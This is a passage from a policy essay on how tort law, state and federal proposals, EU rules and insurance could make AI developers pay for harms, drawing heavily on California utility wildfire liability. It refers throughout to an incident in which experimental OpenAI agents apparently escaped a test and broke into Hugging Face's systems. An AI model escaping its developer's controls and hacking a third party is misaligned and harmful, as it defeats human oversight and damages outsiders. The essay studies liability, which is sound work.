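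A model's defects may also be hard to identify. With a car, an engineer can point to a badly placed fuel tank and propose a better location. The National Law Review notes that a model's output does not come from any specific piece of programming, and that often nobody knows exactly why the model produced it. Plaintiffs may do better to challenge design choices that people made, such as leaving out a filter or letting a conversation continue after the user threatened someone.

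Hugging Face's product liability claim would probably fail because such liability applies to what a company puts on the market, and OpenAI was still testing these models.

### Abnormally dangerous activities

Hugging Face could also argue that testing such models should carry strict liability, as blasting does. The judge would consider how great the risk is, how far reasonable care would reduce it, and how common and valuable to society the activity is. The victim would still have to prove that the activity caused the harm.

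Courts seldom add to the list. They also tend not to apply the rule to a manufacturer that has sold the dangerous object and no longer controls it, so the rule would be hard to use against a developer whose customer misuses a model. It fits better when a system escapes from a developer's own test, because the developer still had control of the system.

The facts that would help Hugging Face prove negligence could weaken its case for strict liability. Bonta argues that OpenAI could have prevented the attack with better isolation and monitoring. If so, reasonable care would have been enough to control the danger, and there is less need for strict liability. But the more OpenAI insists that every major lab struggles to control its models, the more it suggests that testing them is dangerous however careful the lab is, which would support strict liability.

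The result might also depend on how the judge describes the activity. Using AI is now about as common as using electricity, and this rule usually doesn't apply to power lines, partly because they are so common. But only a handful of companies test the hacking abilities of experimental frontier models, so a judge who looked at that activity alone could more easily call it abnormally dangerous. Even then, Hugging Face would have to show property damage, since this rule does not generally cover purely financial losses either.

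### What state frontier laws add

SB 53 in California and the RAISE Act in New York were the first state laws written specifically for frontier developers, and neither lets a victim sue a developer for breaking it. Only California's attorney general can enforce SB 53's penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation, though employees can sue a developer that retaliates against them for reporting a danger. The RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These penalties are small for companies with at least $500 million in revenue.

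Victims may still benefit indirectly. Courts often treat the violation of a safety statute as strong evidence of negligence if the legislature meant the statute to prevent that kind of harm. SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a safety framework, so a plaintiff can compare what a company promised with what it did. The rule on the distance between wires served much the same purpose in the Guejito Fire case.

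The laws would be more useful if they covered more incidents. As enacted, SB 53 defines a reportable loss of control as one that causes death or bodily injury. The break-in at Hugging Face caused neither, so OpenAI might not have had to report it as a loss of control.

### Proposals in Congress

Congress began to consider liability seriously after the break-in. At a Senate hearing on September 30, Josh Hawley, the Republican chair, summed up his position as "if you break it, you pay for it". According to Liu, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told the senators that existing laws might already offer some ways to hold developers responsible.

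Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy have introduced a bill that would make developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking, in civil and criminal court (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Such a law could close the gap in the computer-access statutes that may let a company escape liability because no human knew about the intrusion. But much would depend on what prosecutors had to prove, since it is easier to justify a prison sentence for an executive who ignored reports of escaping agents than for one whose company had taken every known precaution. Hawley has also said that AI developers should face product liability standards (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes his stance as at odds with much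 of his party and the White House.

A week after the hearing, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the CLAIM Act. The bill would clarify when developers are liable for harm their agents cause and make it easier for third parties to sue the developers, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. It addresses the people whom contracts leave out. The same day, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a separate framework for catastrophic AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

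Trahan had taken a different approach in June, when she and the Republican Jay Obernolte proposed overriding state AI laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that one safety group thought their draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Any bill of that kind needs careful wording because most tort law is state law, and a broad override could take away the claims the CLAIM Act is supposed to make easier.

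### The European rule

The European Union has gone further than Congress. Its revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, and expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Ball wrote that Europe's new software liability rules would not cover AI. He seems to have meant a separate AI liability directive, which the European Commission withdrew.

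Under the revised directive, an injured person must prove damage, a defect (meaning the product was less safe than people are entitled to expect) and a causal link between the two, but not that the developer was careless. Courts can order the developer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if it refuses. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, a court may presume the defect or the causal link once the claimant shows that it is likely. A third party's contribution to the harm does not reduce what the developer owes the victim, which would help someone injured through a user's crime.

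The directive has large gaps, however. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damaged property, or lost or corrupted data that they do not use professionally. They cannot claim for purely financial losses. Free, open-source software supplied outside any business is exempt. A developer can also defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, which could matter a great deal for systems that their own makers do not fully understand. Hugging Face could not claim under the directive, because it is a company and the models that attacked it were not on the market.

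### Should a careful developer have to pay?

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil makes the best-known case for strict liability in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He would treat the training and deployment of advanced AI as abnormally dangerous. In a negligence case, the court asks whether the developer left out some specific precaution that a reasonable company would have taken. Weil thinks this question is too narrow, because nobody yet knows how to make these systems reliably safe. A developer could take every precaution known to the industry and still create an unreasonable danger by releasing the model at all. Under strict liability, the court would not have to work out what the developer should have done. (He would also allow punitive damages for near misses.)

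One objection to strict liability is that a developer would pay for all the harm its models cause but collect only part of the benefit. If a model helps a laboratory find a cure, for example, most of the gain goes to patients. Strict liability might then discourage models that would do more good than harm. That would be a loss, but it does not follow that victims should bear the harm. Governments could instead subsidize the benefits, as they already do with medical research.

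Ball worries more about what liability has done to other industries. In his Hyperdimensional essay, he argues that innovation tends to flourish where the law limits liability, citing COVID vaccines, rocket launches, cell phone towers and the internet. He would prefer that businesses and developers agree by contract in advance on who pays for what. AI systems could negotiate the terms, so that a florist would get more generous protection than a hospital, and developers who took part would be shielded from tort claims. He also considers a compromise in which companies would be liable for negligence unless they followed the industry's best practices.

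Rocket launches are a weaker example than they look. The companies involved in a launch waive claims against one another, but federal law also requires the operator to carry insurance for strangers on the ground. Ball's contracts have a similar problem because, as one reader pointed out in a reply to his essay, an injured third party may have no contract with the developer and no obligation to make one. Ball suggests that contracts could provide for third parties, but the developer and its customer would then set the compensation for someone who was not there to object, and both would save money by keeping it low. In the Hugging Face case there was no customer, because OpenAI was running the agents for its own research. Ball accepts that his contracts alone would probably not cover catastrophes.

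Van der Merwe and colleagues value negligence liability because courts can judge each case on its facts as the technology changes, without waiting for a regulator to update its rules. It also gives a developer credit for being careful. But they regard all tort law as a supplement to regulation, partly because a final judgment can take years or even decades and most claims settle first, leaving no ruling to guide later cases. The standard of care for frontier AI may therefore remain vague during the period when it matters most.

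A legislature could keep the negligence standard but make the developer prove that it was careful, as California's regulators do with utilities. The case for shifting the burden is at least as strong for AI, because the developer has the logs, the test results and the people who understand them. A careful developer could still win if it kept good enough records, and a victim like Hugging Face would no longer lose merely because OpenAI held the evidence.

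## Whether liability makes companies more careful

Making a company pay for an accident compensates the victims and gives the company a reason to prevent the next one. Economists care most about prevention, because compensation only moves a loss from one person to another. California's utilities are a useful test of whether liability prevents accidents. Since 1999, courts have made them pay for fires even when they were not at fault, and the utilities have responded in very different ways.

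### The theory

A precaution is worth taking if it costs less than the expected harm it prevents. Expected harm is the size of the harm multiplied by its probability. In a hypothetical example, an AI developer has a 0.1 percent chance each year of causing an accident that does $100 billion of damage, so the expected harm is $100 million a year. Better monitoring would cost $40 million a year and halve the chance of an accident. It would prevent $50 million of expected harm a year, so society would be $10 million a year better off.

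A developer that had to pay for all the damage, and could afford to, would buy the monitoring out of self-interest. But suppose the company is worth only $20 billion. Its owners cannot lose more than that, so the monitoring saves them just $10 million a year, and they turn it down. Economists call such a company judgment-proof because victims could never collect the full judgment. Weil points out in the magazine Noema that once an accident is bad enough to bankrupt the company, the company has no financial reason to care how much worse the accident gets.

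Strict liability can make this problem worse because the monitoring only halves the owners' expected loss. Under negligence, a developer that monitors properly owes nothing even if the accident happens, so the monitoring saves the owners the whole expected loss. A developer worth $50 billion would buy the monitoring under negligence, where it saves $50 million a year, but not under strict liability, where it saves $25 million. Negligence loses this advantage if courts cannot tell which precautions were reasonable, which is Weil's worry about AI.

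The main advantage of strict liability is that it also affects how much of a risky activity a company does. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) uses driving to illustrate the difference between taking more care and doing less of an activity, since people can drive more cautiously or drive fewer miles. Even with the monitoring, the developer in the example causes $50 million of expected harm a year. A careful developer would not have to pay for that harm under negligence, so it could ignore the harm when deciding whether to release the model at all. Strict liability would make the developer count that harm in its decision if it could afford the damages.

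Weil wants developers to make that calculation. In a 2024 AXRP podcast interview, *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, he said that a developer who saw a one-in-a-million chance of causing human extinction should wait, perhaps six months, for better ways to examine its model. A utility has less freedom to cut back because it has a duty to serve, although a power shutoff does cut service for a day or two.

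The theory assumes that companies know the odds and respond to them rationally. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, lists several reasons why they may not, including overconfidence, competition and the hope of a government bailout.

### Weil's punitive damages

Weil proposes making judgment-proof developers pay for catastrophic risk before a catastrophe happens. If a model caused a smaller accident that could easily have been much worse, the jury would add punitive damages, beyond the victim's own loss, to reflect the larger danger.

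In the invented example, the $20 billion developer ignores the other $80 billion of damage, or $80 million of expected harm a year. Suppose the same weak monitoring also causes a $10 million accident about once every five years. If each small accident brought $400 million in punitive damages, the developer would expect to pay another $80 million a year. Monitoring that halved the chance of both kinds of accident would then save the developer $51 million a year, so it would buy the monitoring.

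A jury would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that did not happen. In the interview, Weil imagines a system that has one chance in 10,000 of killing a million people, and one chance in a million of wiping out humanity. At $10 million a life, roughly the figure American regulators use, the expected harm is $1 billion from the first risk and $80 billion from the second, even counting only people alive today. Nearly the whole award would therefore depend on the estimated chance of extinction, and Weil acknowledges that people who study AI safety deeply disagree about that chance.

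Weil expects the two sides to call opposing experts. He argues that individual juries can guess wrong as long as juries do not consistently guess too high or too low, because developers respond to what they expect to pay. This would be more reassuring if each developer faced many such cases. A single award ten times too high could bankrupt a company over a modest accident.

The developer might also fix the wrong problem. Suppose it could prevent all the small accidents for $15 million a year without making the large one less likely. It would save $82 million a year in expected payments, and the public would be in almost as much danger as before. A reader raised this concern about Weil's summary of his proposal, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, and Weil agreed the risk was real. He would base punitive damages on how much the best way of preventing the small accident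 would also reduce the chance of a catastrophe. He also concedes that his framework would not work well if catastrophes came without smaller accidents first.

Large awards for near misses would also give developers a reason to hide them. The California Earthquake Authority argues that utilities already have a reason not to share such information, because regulators and plaintiffs could use it against them. One option it gives is a confidential reporting system like the one NASA runs for aviation, with legal protection for people who report in good faith. The damages Weil proposes would depend on the same kind of information coming out in court.

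American law would have to change too. Punitive damages currently require malice or recklessness, and Weil knows of no precedent for basing them on harm that never happened. The Constitution also limits them in proportion to the victim's loss. The US Supreme Court has said that few awards above a single-digit ratio will be constitutional, but the ratio in the invented example would have to be 40 to 1. Weil thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to adopt his proposal. Legislatures could also announce the rule in advance, whereas courts have to wait for a case.

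The break-in at Hugging Face seems to be the sort of accident Weil has in mind, because the damage was limited but could have been much worse. But a court can award punitive damages only if the underlying claim succeeds, and Hugging Face may not have a valid claim if its losses were purely financial. So a near miss may give no one the right to sue for damages, even if it reveals a great deal about the developer.

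Besides punitive damages, the framework Weil presented at Harvard College (2026) in February included strict liability and a requirement that developers carry more insurance as a model's dangerous capabilities grew. An insurer might take a risk seriously even if the developer's own managers did not.

### Two utilities under the same rule

SDG&E took more precautions after its 2007 fires. Gershunov's *Wildfires and Powerline Ignitions* (2025) credits the Witch Fire, and particularly the litigation over it, with making California's approach to wildfires more proactive and leading to power shutoffs. In 2008, SDG&E asked to use shutoffs. The state commission refused, but allowed them from 2012. According to Joseph's study of the utilities, SDG&E also adopted many other precautions voluntarily and was more willing than PG&E or Edison to support safety rules that activists proposed.

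PG&E was liable under the same rule and had the example of SDG&E's fires, but it resisted fire-safety measures. When the commission told the other two utilities to write fire prevention plans in 2012, it asked PG&E only to make a good-faith effort to determine whether it needed one. PG&E decided it did not and submitted a six-page summary of its precautions. It also opposed detailed maps of fire-prone areas and a requirement to report every fire its equipment started. A former commissioner rated its obstructiveness at nine out of ten.

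PG&E also had warnings. A gas pipeline explosion in 2010 led to six felony convictions and exposed serious problems in its gas division's safety culture. In 2015 its equipment started the Butte Fire, which killed two people. The commission still did not require a wildfire plan, and it had no wildfire prevention specialist on staff throughout the decade to 2018. In 2017 PG&E's equipment started 17 of the 21 major fires in Northern California. The Camp Fire followed a year later. The Camp Fire prosecutor concluded that PG&E's transmission division had cut inspection costs in nearly the same way as the gas division.

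Joseph found that the profit motive predicted most of the utilities' decisions, especially PG&E's. Because a utility keeps unspent maintenance money, skipping an inspection brings a guaranteed gain now and a small chance of a huge loss later. In theory, that possible loss should outweigh the gain, but only if managers believe it is likely enough. If the developer in the invented example thought its yearly chance of an accident was 0.01 percent instead of 0.1 percent, the $40 million monitoring would seem worth only $5 million, even if the developer could pay for all the damage.

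Fines did little to correct this. The state commission (CPUC) approved a settlement in which SDG&E paid $14.75 million in penalties over the 2007 fires, less than 1 percent of the $2.4 billion SDG&E spent on claims and legal fees. PG&E pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter over the Camp Fire, and the court fined it $3.5 million. The CPUC imposed a much larger penalty of $1.9 billion, but even this was small compared with the claims of up to $30 billion that pushed PG&E into bankruptcy.

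Managers' pay is another reason liability may have little effect. A fire can ruin shareholders years after an executive has collected a bonus for cutting costs. California now encourages utilities to link executive pay to safety, but the California Earthquake Authority reports that only PG&E has done this for long-term pay. Wara, one of Joseph's interviewees, thinks the policy would be much more effective if executives had to wait ten years or more for some of their pay, and lost much of it if a disaster happened in the meantime.

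The contrast between SDG&E and PG&E suggests, but does not prove, that having to pay for a disaster changes a company more than knowing it could be liable for one. The companies also differed in other ways. PG&E's territory is far larger, and the company's president said that only 15 percent of it was at high risk in 2012, a share that more than tripled by 2019. Precautions may therefore have seemed less urgent there, and would have cost more. But Wara sees the same pattern outside California. Hawaiian Electric decided against using shutoffs and considered its territory less prone to catastrophic fires than California. In 2023 its equipment started the Lahaina fire, which killed about 100 people.

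### Measuring the effect

In a doctoral dissertation, *Essays in Public Economics*, Malloy (2023) measured how liability affected utilities' use of precautionary power shutoffs. Malloy argues that before November 2017 utilities expected to recover uninsured fire costs from their customers. The commission's decision against SDG&E that month made it more likely that shareholders would pay. SDG&E cut the power on 0.1 percent of days with a heightened risk of fire before the decision and on 4 percent afterward.

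To separate the effect of the decision from other changes, Malloy compared lines in fire-prone areas with lines in safer ones and adjusted for the weather. This comparison is weak because SDG&E had little reason to shut off the safer lines at any time, so they are poor evidence of what it would have done on the dangerous ones without the decision. Devastating fires had also swept Northern California only weeks before the decision, and the Camp Fire came a year after it. Those fires might have made SDG&E more cautious whatever the commission decided. The financial change was also less sudden than Malloy suggests, because the commission had already refused in 2012 to let SDG&E and PG&E set up an account for recovering wildfire costs.

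Malloy's other test covers all three large utilities from 2018 to 2020 and is more convincing. For each day, he worked out which areas were downwind of a utility's lines and what it would cost to replace the buildings there. When that cost was higher by 10 percent, or about $680 million, a shutoff was roughly twice as likely. Shutoffs also increased with the average cost of a building, which suggests that the utilities were responding to money and not only to the number of people at risk.

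Wind direction may still bias the result. California's most dangerous winds blow from the inland deserts toward the coast, where property is expensive, so the value of the buildings downwind may be highest on the days when a fire is most likely. Malloy adjusts for wind speed and humidity, which should remove much but perhaps not all of this problem.

He also found that shutoffs became more common as the value of the buildings downwind rose to about $10 billion, then less common above that. This is not strong evidence that the utilities were judgment-proof, although judgment-proof companies would be expected to behave this way. The $10 billion is the cost of replacing every building in the area, and few fires would destroy them all. The state also created the Wildfire Fund in the middle of the period, and PG&E was in bankruptcy for about half of it.

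Malloy cites evidence from other industries that supports the theory. Yoder (2008) found that fewer planned burns escaped from private land after states adopted strict liability. Boomhower (2019) studied a Texas rule that made oil and gas companies insure against damage beyond what they could pay themselves. Production shifted toward larger companies with better environmental records.

Malloy did not measure whether the 2017 decision led to fewer fires, nor did he measure tree trimming or repairs, which take longer to increase than shutoffs. His theoretical model suggests that utilities may do less trimming and repair work if they rely more on shutoffs. If so, a large increase in shutoffs could make the utilities' safety improvements look greater than they were.

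### Spending too much

After 2018, the complaint about utilities became that they spend too much on preventing wildfires. The three large companies spent more than $40 billion on prevention from 2019 to 2024, and the California Earthquake Authority expects them to spend about $9 billion a year through 2028. Wildfire costs now add roughly $20 to $40 to a customer's monthly bill. The Authority argues that utilities keep trying to prevent every possible fire, "even at extraordinary costs to ratepayers", because their liability is potentially unlimited and the state has never defined how much remaining risk is acceptable.

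A utility may gain from a project that costs its customers far more than it is worth, because utilities pass nearly all of their prevention costs on to customers, as Travis Ritchie explains in Legal Planet's *$75k and a Dead Bird* (2026), while shareholders may have to pay for a fire. Liability alone does not explain such overspending. If a $200 million project prevented only $50 million of expected damage, a company paying for both would rather risk the damage.

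The profit utilities earn on construction can also distort their choice of precautions. Edison calculated that covering bare wires reduced wildfire risk four times as much per dollar as burying them. Experts told Joseph that PG&E probably preferred burying lines because of the profit it could earn on construction. Ritchie notes that utilities concentrate on their own equipment, although it causes only a minority of California's fires. Resources' *Contributing Factors* notes that homeowners can reduce the damage by clearing flammable material from around their houses, but have less reason to do so if the utility has to pay for everything.

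The Authority does not show how much of the $40 billion was wasted. By its own account, there is no objective basis for deciding whether further spending is justified. Laws passed in 2018 and 2019 also required utilities to plan and carry out more precautions, so liability was not the only cause of the spending. The Authority, which runs the Wildfire Fund that pays for damage from the fires, recommends limiting utilities' liability. Stanford Law School's *The Laws That Hold Utilities Liable for Wildfires are Changing* (2025) warns that such limits may do more harm than good unless states also address the growing danger of fire.

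Malloy's evidence of excessive precaution is more direct, though very uncertain. He estimates that, in the short run, the extra shutoffs after 2017 cost between $17 million and $7 billion more than they saved, depending on how much customers value their electricity. He leaves out deaths and values homes only at the cost of rebuilding them. But his explanation is plausible: a utility that cuts the power loses some sales, while its customers bear most of the cost.

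### What to expect from AI developers

An AI developer has no captive customers to charge for monitoring and testing, so it is more likely to spend too little on safety, as PG&E did before 2017, than too much. However, heavy liability could make developers too willing to restrict their models, because users bear some of the harm. If a developer blocked all questions about viruses, for example, it might lose a few subscriptions while medical researchers lost a valuable tool. Competition for customers would discourage such restrictions.

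PG&E's record also suggests that one AI developer's disaster may not be enough to make its competitors more careful. PG&E saw SDG&E pay for its 2007 fires and still resisted new precautions for a decade. A similar delay could be more dangerous in AI. Power lines stay in place for decades, so a utility can apply what it learns from a fire to the same equipment, but a frontier developer may have replaced its model several times before a lawsuit over the first one ends.

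Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, rejects the view of van der Merwe and colleagues that tort law should mainly fill gaps until better regulation arrives. California's experience favors their view, because liability without fault did not make PG&E careful enough, and the state eventually required detailed safety plans and created an agency to review them. The experts Joseph interviewed thought these measures had greatly reduced the danger, although some had worked for or advised the agency.

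The utility record cannot show whether strict liability would make AI developers more careful than negligence would. Courts had made California's utilities strictly liable for property damage long before 2017, so Malloy could not compare the two rules. He studied a change in who would bear the cost after a utility failed to prove that it had acted prudently. His results therefore offer more support for requiring developers to prove they were careful than for making them pay even when they were.

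## When damages exceed what a company can pay

When a company cannot pay the damages it owes, someone else bears them. PG&E's bankruptcy shows who in unusual detail, because the trust that compensated its wildfire victims has published its accounts since 2020. The trust made its last payment in October 2026.

### PG&E runs out of money

The Northern California fires of October 2017 killed 44 people and destroyed about 8,900 buildings. The Camp Fire destroyed almost 14,000 homes a year later. By January 2019 owners had filed about $17 billion in insurance claims for the two disasters. PG&E warned investors in its *Form 8-K* (2019) that its liability could exceed $30 billion, not counting fines or punitive damages.

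PG&E had $1.5 billion in cash and $1.4 billion in wildfire insurance for 2018, according to TribLive. A new state law also let the company borrow against its customers' future bills, but the law covered only the 2017 fires, and PG&E expected approval to take years.

PG&E filed for bankruptcy on January 29, 2019, under Chapter 11, which lets a company keep operating while it works out how to pay its creditors. Fortune's *PG&E Officially Files for Bankruptcy Under the Financial Strain of California Wildfires* (2019) reported that the company listed more than $50 billion in liabilities, which included debts to lenders and suppliers as well as wildfire claims. At least 5,600 people had already sued, and the first trial over the 2017 fires was due to start that September. The filing automatically halted the victims' lawsuits, so they had to file claims in the bankruptcy and negotiate instead.

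Bankruptcy judge Dennis Montali approved the two main settlements in December 2019. KTVU's *Judge confirms PG&E bankruptcy exit plan including $25.5B for wildfire losses* reports that PG&E would pay $25.5 billion in all: $13.5 billion to a trust for individual victims, $11 billion to insurers and $1 billion to public agencies. The insurers would be paid in cash, while the victims would get half of their money in PG&E stock.

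Many survivors were upset that nobody could tell them when the trust would be able to sell that stock. *Memorandum Decision* (Montali, 2020) confirmed the whole plan on June 17, 2020, only weeks after a mediator settled the terms. One victim, William Abrams, objected that investors had taken over the process for quick profits. Montali replied that the victims had voted overwhelmingly for the plan. He also had little time, because PG&E could join the state's new Wildfire Fund only if it had a confirmed plan by June 30. He wrote that the only other option was to leave everyone where they had been for seventeen months.

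### What the victims received

The Fire Victim Trust opened on July 1, 2020 with $5.39 billion in cash and $4.31 billion in stock, according to audited accounts it filed in court (Fire Victim Trust, 2023). PG&E added another $1.35 billion in cash over the next two and a half years. The stock was worth about $2.4 billion less than the $6.75 billion the victims had expected, so the trustee held it and waited for the price to rise.

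The victims' compensation depended on the share price of PG&E, the company that had burned their homes. The shares traded at around $10 in mid-2021 and had to reach about $14 for the victims' trust to be worth the full $13.5 billion, according to United Policyholders' *After years of deadly fires, PG&E again vows to do better*. The Dixie Fire, which also started at a PG&E line, burned 900,000 acres that summer, and RTO Insider's *PG&E Value Lags as Dixie Fire Rages* reported that the fire was keeping the price near $9. A year after PG&E's bankruptcy ended, the trust had paid out only $436 million.

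The trust first paid each victim 30 percent of the approved award, as Insurance Journal (2021) reported, and raised the share as it sold stock and settled more claims:

| Date | Total share of each award |
|---|---|
| March 2021 | 30% |
| February 2022 | 45% |
| January 2023 | 60% |
| April 2024 | 66% |
| October 2024 | 70% |
| October 2026 | 71.25% |

The trust gained by waiting for a better share price. By April 2023 it had sold 350 million of its 477 million shares for $4.99 billion, more than the whole holding had been worth at the start. But the Fire Victim Trust (2026) reports awards of $19.57 billion, so even $13.5 billion in cash on the first day would have covered only 69 percent of them. Paying in stock delayed the victims' compensation. The rest of the shortfall, about $5.6 billion, arose because the parties had agreed on too small a settlement before anyone had added up the individual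 losses.

In October 2026 California's governor signed a bill ordering state regulators to recommend how utilities could cover that shortfall, according to FireRescue1's *Calif. governor signs bill ordering study on compensating PG&E wildfire victims* (2026). The recommendations are due by 2028, about ten years after families lost their houses in the Camp Fire.

### Who else paid

Insurers also recovered less than they lost, and they generally make up such losses through higher premiums. Federal agencies had claimed nearly $4 billion, mostly for disaster relief, but settled for $1 billion, payable only after the victims had been paid in full. The victims never were, so federal taxpayers seem to have recovered nothing from that settlement.

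PG&E's shareholders lost most of their investment in a stock that had traded at about $70 before the 2017 fires, but they kept part of the company. When a bankrupt company's creditors are not paid in full, its owners normally get nothing unless the creditors agree otherwise. Here the victims had voted for the plan. Montali even mentioned PG&E's "obvious solvency" while handling a contract dispute.

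Lenders and suppliers did much better than the victims. The plan left most of their claims intact, although some bondholders had to exchange their bonds for new ones. A company that hopes to borrow again has a reason to look after its lenders that doesn't apply to fire victims, because a bank can refuse to lend to a utility that has treated other banks badly.

The effect on customers is harder to measure. State regulators found that the plan would not, on average, raise rates. But the California Earthquake Authority reports that customers paid for higher operating costs and that the bankruptcy stalled PG&E's investments in clean energy.

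### Negligence can ruin a utility too

The Camp Fire victims would probably have won their claims against PG&E even under a negligence rule, given that the company pleaded guilty over the fire. California's no-fault rule, which gets much of the blame for PG&E's collapse, did make the claims easier to prove. But utilities in Oregon and Hawaii have since incurred billions of dollars in liabilities without that rule.

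PacifiCorp left its power lines on during a windstorm in Oregon over Labor Day weekend in 2020. In June 2023 a Portland jury found the company grossly negligent and awarded about $90 million to 17 property owners, or more than $5 million each. Stanford Law School notes that a significant part of PacifiCorp's liability is for suffering and punitive damages, which inverse condemnation does not cover. A negligence verdict can therefore cost more per victim than liability without fault. By the end of 2024 PacifiCorp had recorded more than $2.7 billion in expected wildfire losses, and many claims were still unresolved.

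PacifiCorp's owner, Berkshire Hathaway, had more than $300 billion in cash at the time. That does not guarantee that the victims will be paid, because a parent company is not normally liable for its subsidiary's debts.

Hawaiian Electric came closer to failing. Within weeks of the 2023 Lahaina fire, it had lost most of its market value and its credit rating had fallen to junk, meaning lenders saw a serious risk of default. A year later it warned that it might not survive. It avoided bankruptcy through a $4.04 billion settlement of all the main claims. It owes $1.99 billion of that total, in four yearly installments. The state of Hawaii agreed to pay about $800 million, and a large landowner more than $870 million. No court decided whether Hawaiian Electric had been careless.

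The landowner's share of the damages is a useful precedent. The fire spread through dry vegetation on its property, and making the landowner pay gives others a reason to clear dry vegetation from their land. Splitting the damages also left the utility with an amount it could pay.

### Edison after the Eaton Fire

Southern California Edison may owe more than either of them. The Eaton Fire of January 2025 destroyed much of Altadena, near Los Angeles, and early estimates put insured losses alone above $15 billion. Suspicion fell on an idle Edison transmission line. Claims Journal's *Edison Says Its Equipment Likely Associated With 2025 LA Fire* (2026) reports that Pedro Pizarro, chief executive of Edison's parent company, told investors in July 2026 that "no other viable alternatives have appeared" to explain the fire.

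Edison set up its own compensation program in late 2025 without waiting for a court to decide, and by July 2026 it had offered victims more than $750 million, according to Claims Journal's *California Utility Says It's Offered $750M in Program for Eaton Fire Victims* (2026). Many victims are suing instead. *Lack of wildfire reform is having 'dire and escalating impacts': SCE* (DiGangi, 2026) counts about 2,000 lawsuits with 38,000 plaintiffs.

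The Wildfire Fund should pay most of these claims, but the claims could exhaust it. Edison and the other utilities wanted the legislature to limit fire claims before that happened. Kuang and Sumagaysay (2026) report in *After weeks of pushback, Newsom drops his utility wildfire cost plan* that Governor Newsom backed the utilities, then dropped his plan in August after lawmakers refused to move the burden to insurers and survivors. The credit agency Fitch then changed its outlook on Edison to negative, a sign that it may cut the company's rating.

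Pizarro warned in September that if Edison's credit rating fell to junk, its customers would pay hundreds of millions of dollars more (Claims Journal, *Edison CEO Warns Wildfire Impasse Risks Higher Customer Bills*, 2026). Utilities regularly borrow to build and repair their networks, and customers pay the interest through their bills. In October he said that without reform Edison would request less money for projects that support clean energy and economic growth (24/7 Wall St., *Edison International Q3 2026*, 2026). PG&E had already postponed about $2 billion of investment (Vacar and Rasmus, *PGE to defer $2B in capital investments after wildfire reforms collapse*, 2026).

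Pizarro was lobbying for a law that would save his shareholders money, so his warnings deserve some skepticism. But he is right that a utility such as Edison can pass the cost of its liability on to customers long before it nears bankruptcy.

### Why the state steps in

California could not have let PG&E close, because about 16 million people depended on it and had no other supplier. Somebody had to keep running the same dangerous lines without interruption, and nobody else had the crews or control rooms to do it. Selling the company's assets probably wouldn't have helped the victims either, since a power network is worth little to anyone who isn't using it to sell power.

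The credit ratings of Edison and SDG&E were also falling, and a further cut could have put the two companies in default on billions of dollars of debt. Together with PG&E, they serve up to 80 percent of California's households.

A state can keep a utility in business without protecting its owners or managers. When PG&E first presented its bankruptcy plan, Governor Newsom called the victims' settlement fair but rejected the plan and demanded a new board and stronger finances, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute. A 2020 law also lets the state take over PG&E if the company keeps committing serious safety violations. Without conditions like these, a company that expects a rescue has less reason to be careful.

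### How much could an AI developer pay?

PG&E had less than $3 billion in cash and insurance but agreed to pay $25.5 billion. Investors and lenders gave it the money because they knew that its customers could not leave and that it would still be collecting electricity bills in thirty years. By the same reasoning, an AI developer's ability to pay depends largely on how much it would still earn after a disaster.

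Google and Meta would still have advertising income to pay damages from. Google's parent, Alphabet, made more than $100 billion in profit in both 2024 and 2025, so a bill the size of PG&E's settlement would take about three months of its profits. Meta, which earned about $60 billion in each of those years, would need about five months.

OpenAI and Anthropic are in a much weaker position because they have depended on investors to pay for their growth. Investors have valued each at hundreds of billions of dollars, but those valuations are estimates of future profits, which a disaster would lower. PG&E's shares lost almost half their value on the day it announced its bankruptcy, even though its customers had no other utility to switch to. An AI developer might lose its customers and its next round of funding in the same month. SpaceX, which bought the developer xAI in early 2026, is in between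 because it also earns money from rockets and satellite internet.

Frontier AI developers can pay smaller claims. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had copied from pirate libraries. Days earlier, it had announced raising $13 billion from investors.

Victims may go unpaid even when a company has wealthy owners, as may happen with PacifiCorp. Microsoft is a major shareholder in OpenAI, but a shareholder can normally lose only what it has invested. A developer inside a rich group could also move its riskiest experiments into a small subsidiary with few assets. Courts sometimes make a parent company pay if it set up the subsidiary just to avoid debts, but victims cannot count on that.

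### What insurance covers

Developers say little about their liability insurance. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though one person familiar with the policy said the amount was much lower. Even $300 million is about a fifth of what Anthropic paid the book authors. The newspaper also reported that both companies had considered setting aside investors' money to settle claims.

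Insurers can cover a large loss at one company, but they worry more about one faulty model causing thousands of losses on the same day. Insurance works best when losses are independent, as house fires usually are, because premiums from the houses that don't burn pay for the ones that do. A wildfire causes many losses at once within one region, and an error in a widely used model could do the same wherever the model is used.

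Some insurers are therefore excluding AI from ordinary business policies. In late 2025, AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley asked American regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude it. Berkley's wording would rule out claims over any actual or alleged use of AI. AIG said at the time that it had no plans to use its exclusions. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for injury and property damage caused by generative AI. Since 2023, Lloyd's of London has required its cyber insurers to exclude the most damaging state-backed attacks.

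Most of these exclusions apply to businesses that use AI, not to the developers, but they still matter to victims. If a hospital's AI system injures a patient and the developer is bankrupt, the patient might sue the hospital and find that its insurance policy does not cover harm caused by AI.

### The size of a catastrophe

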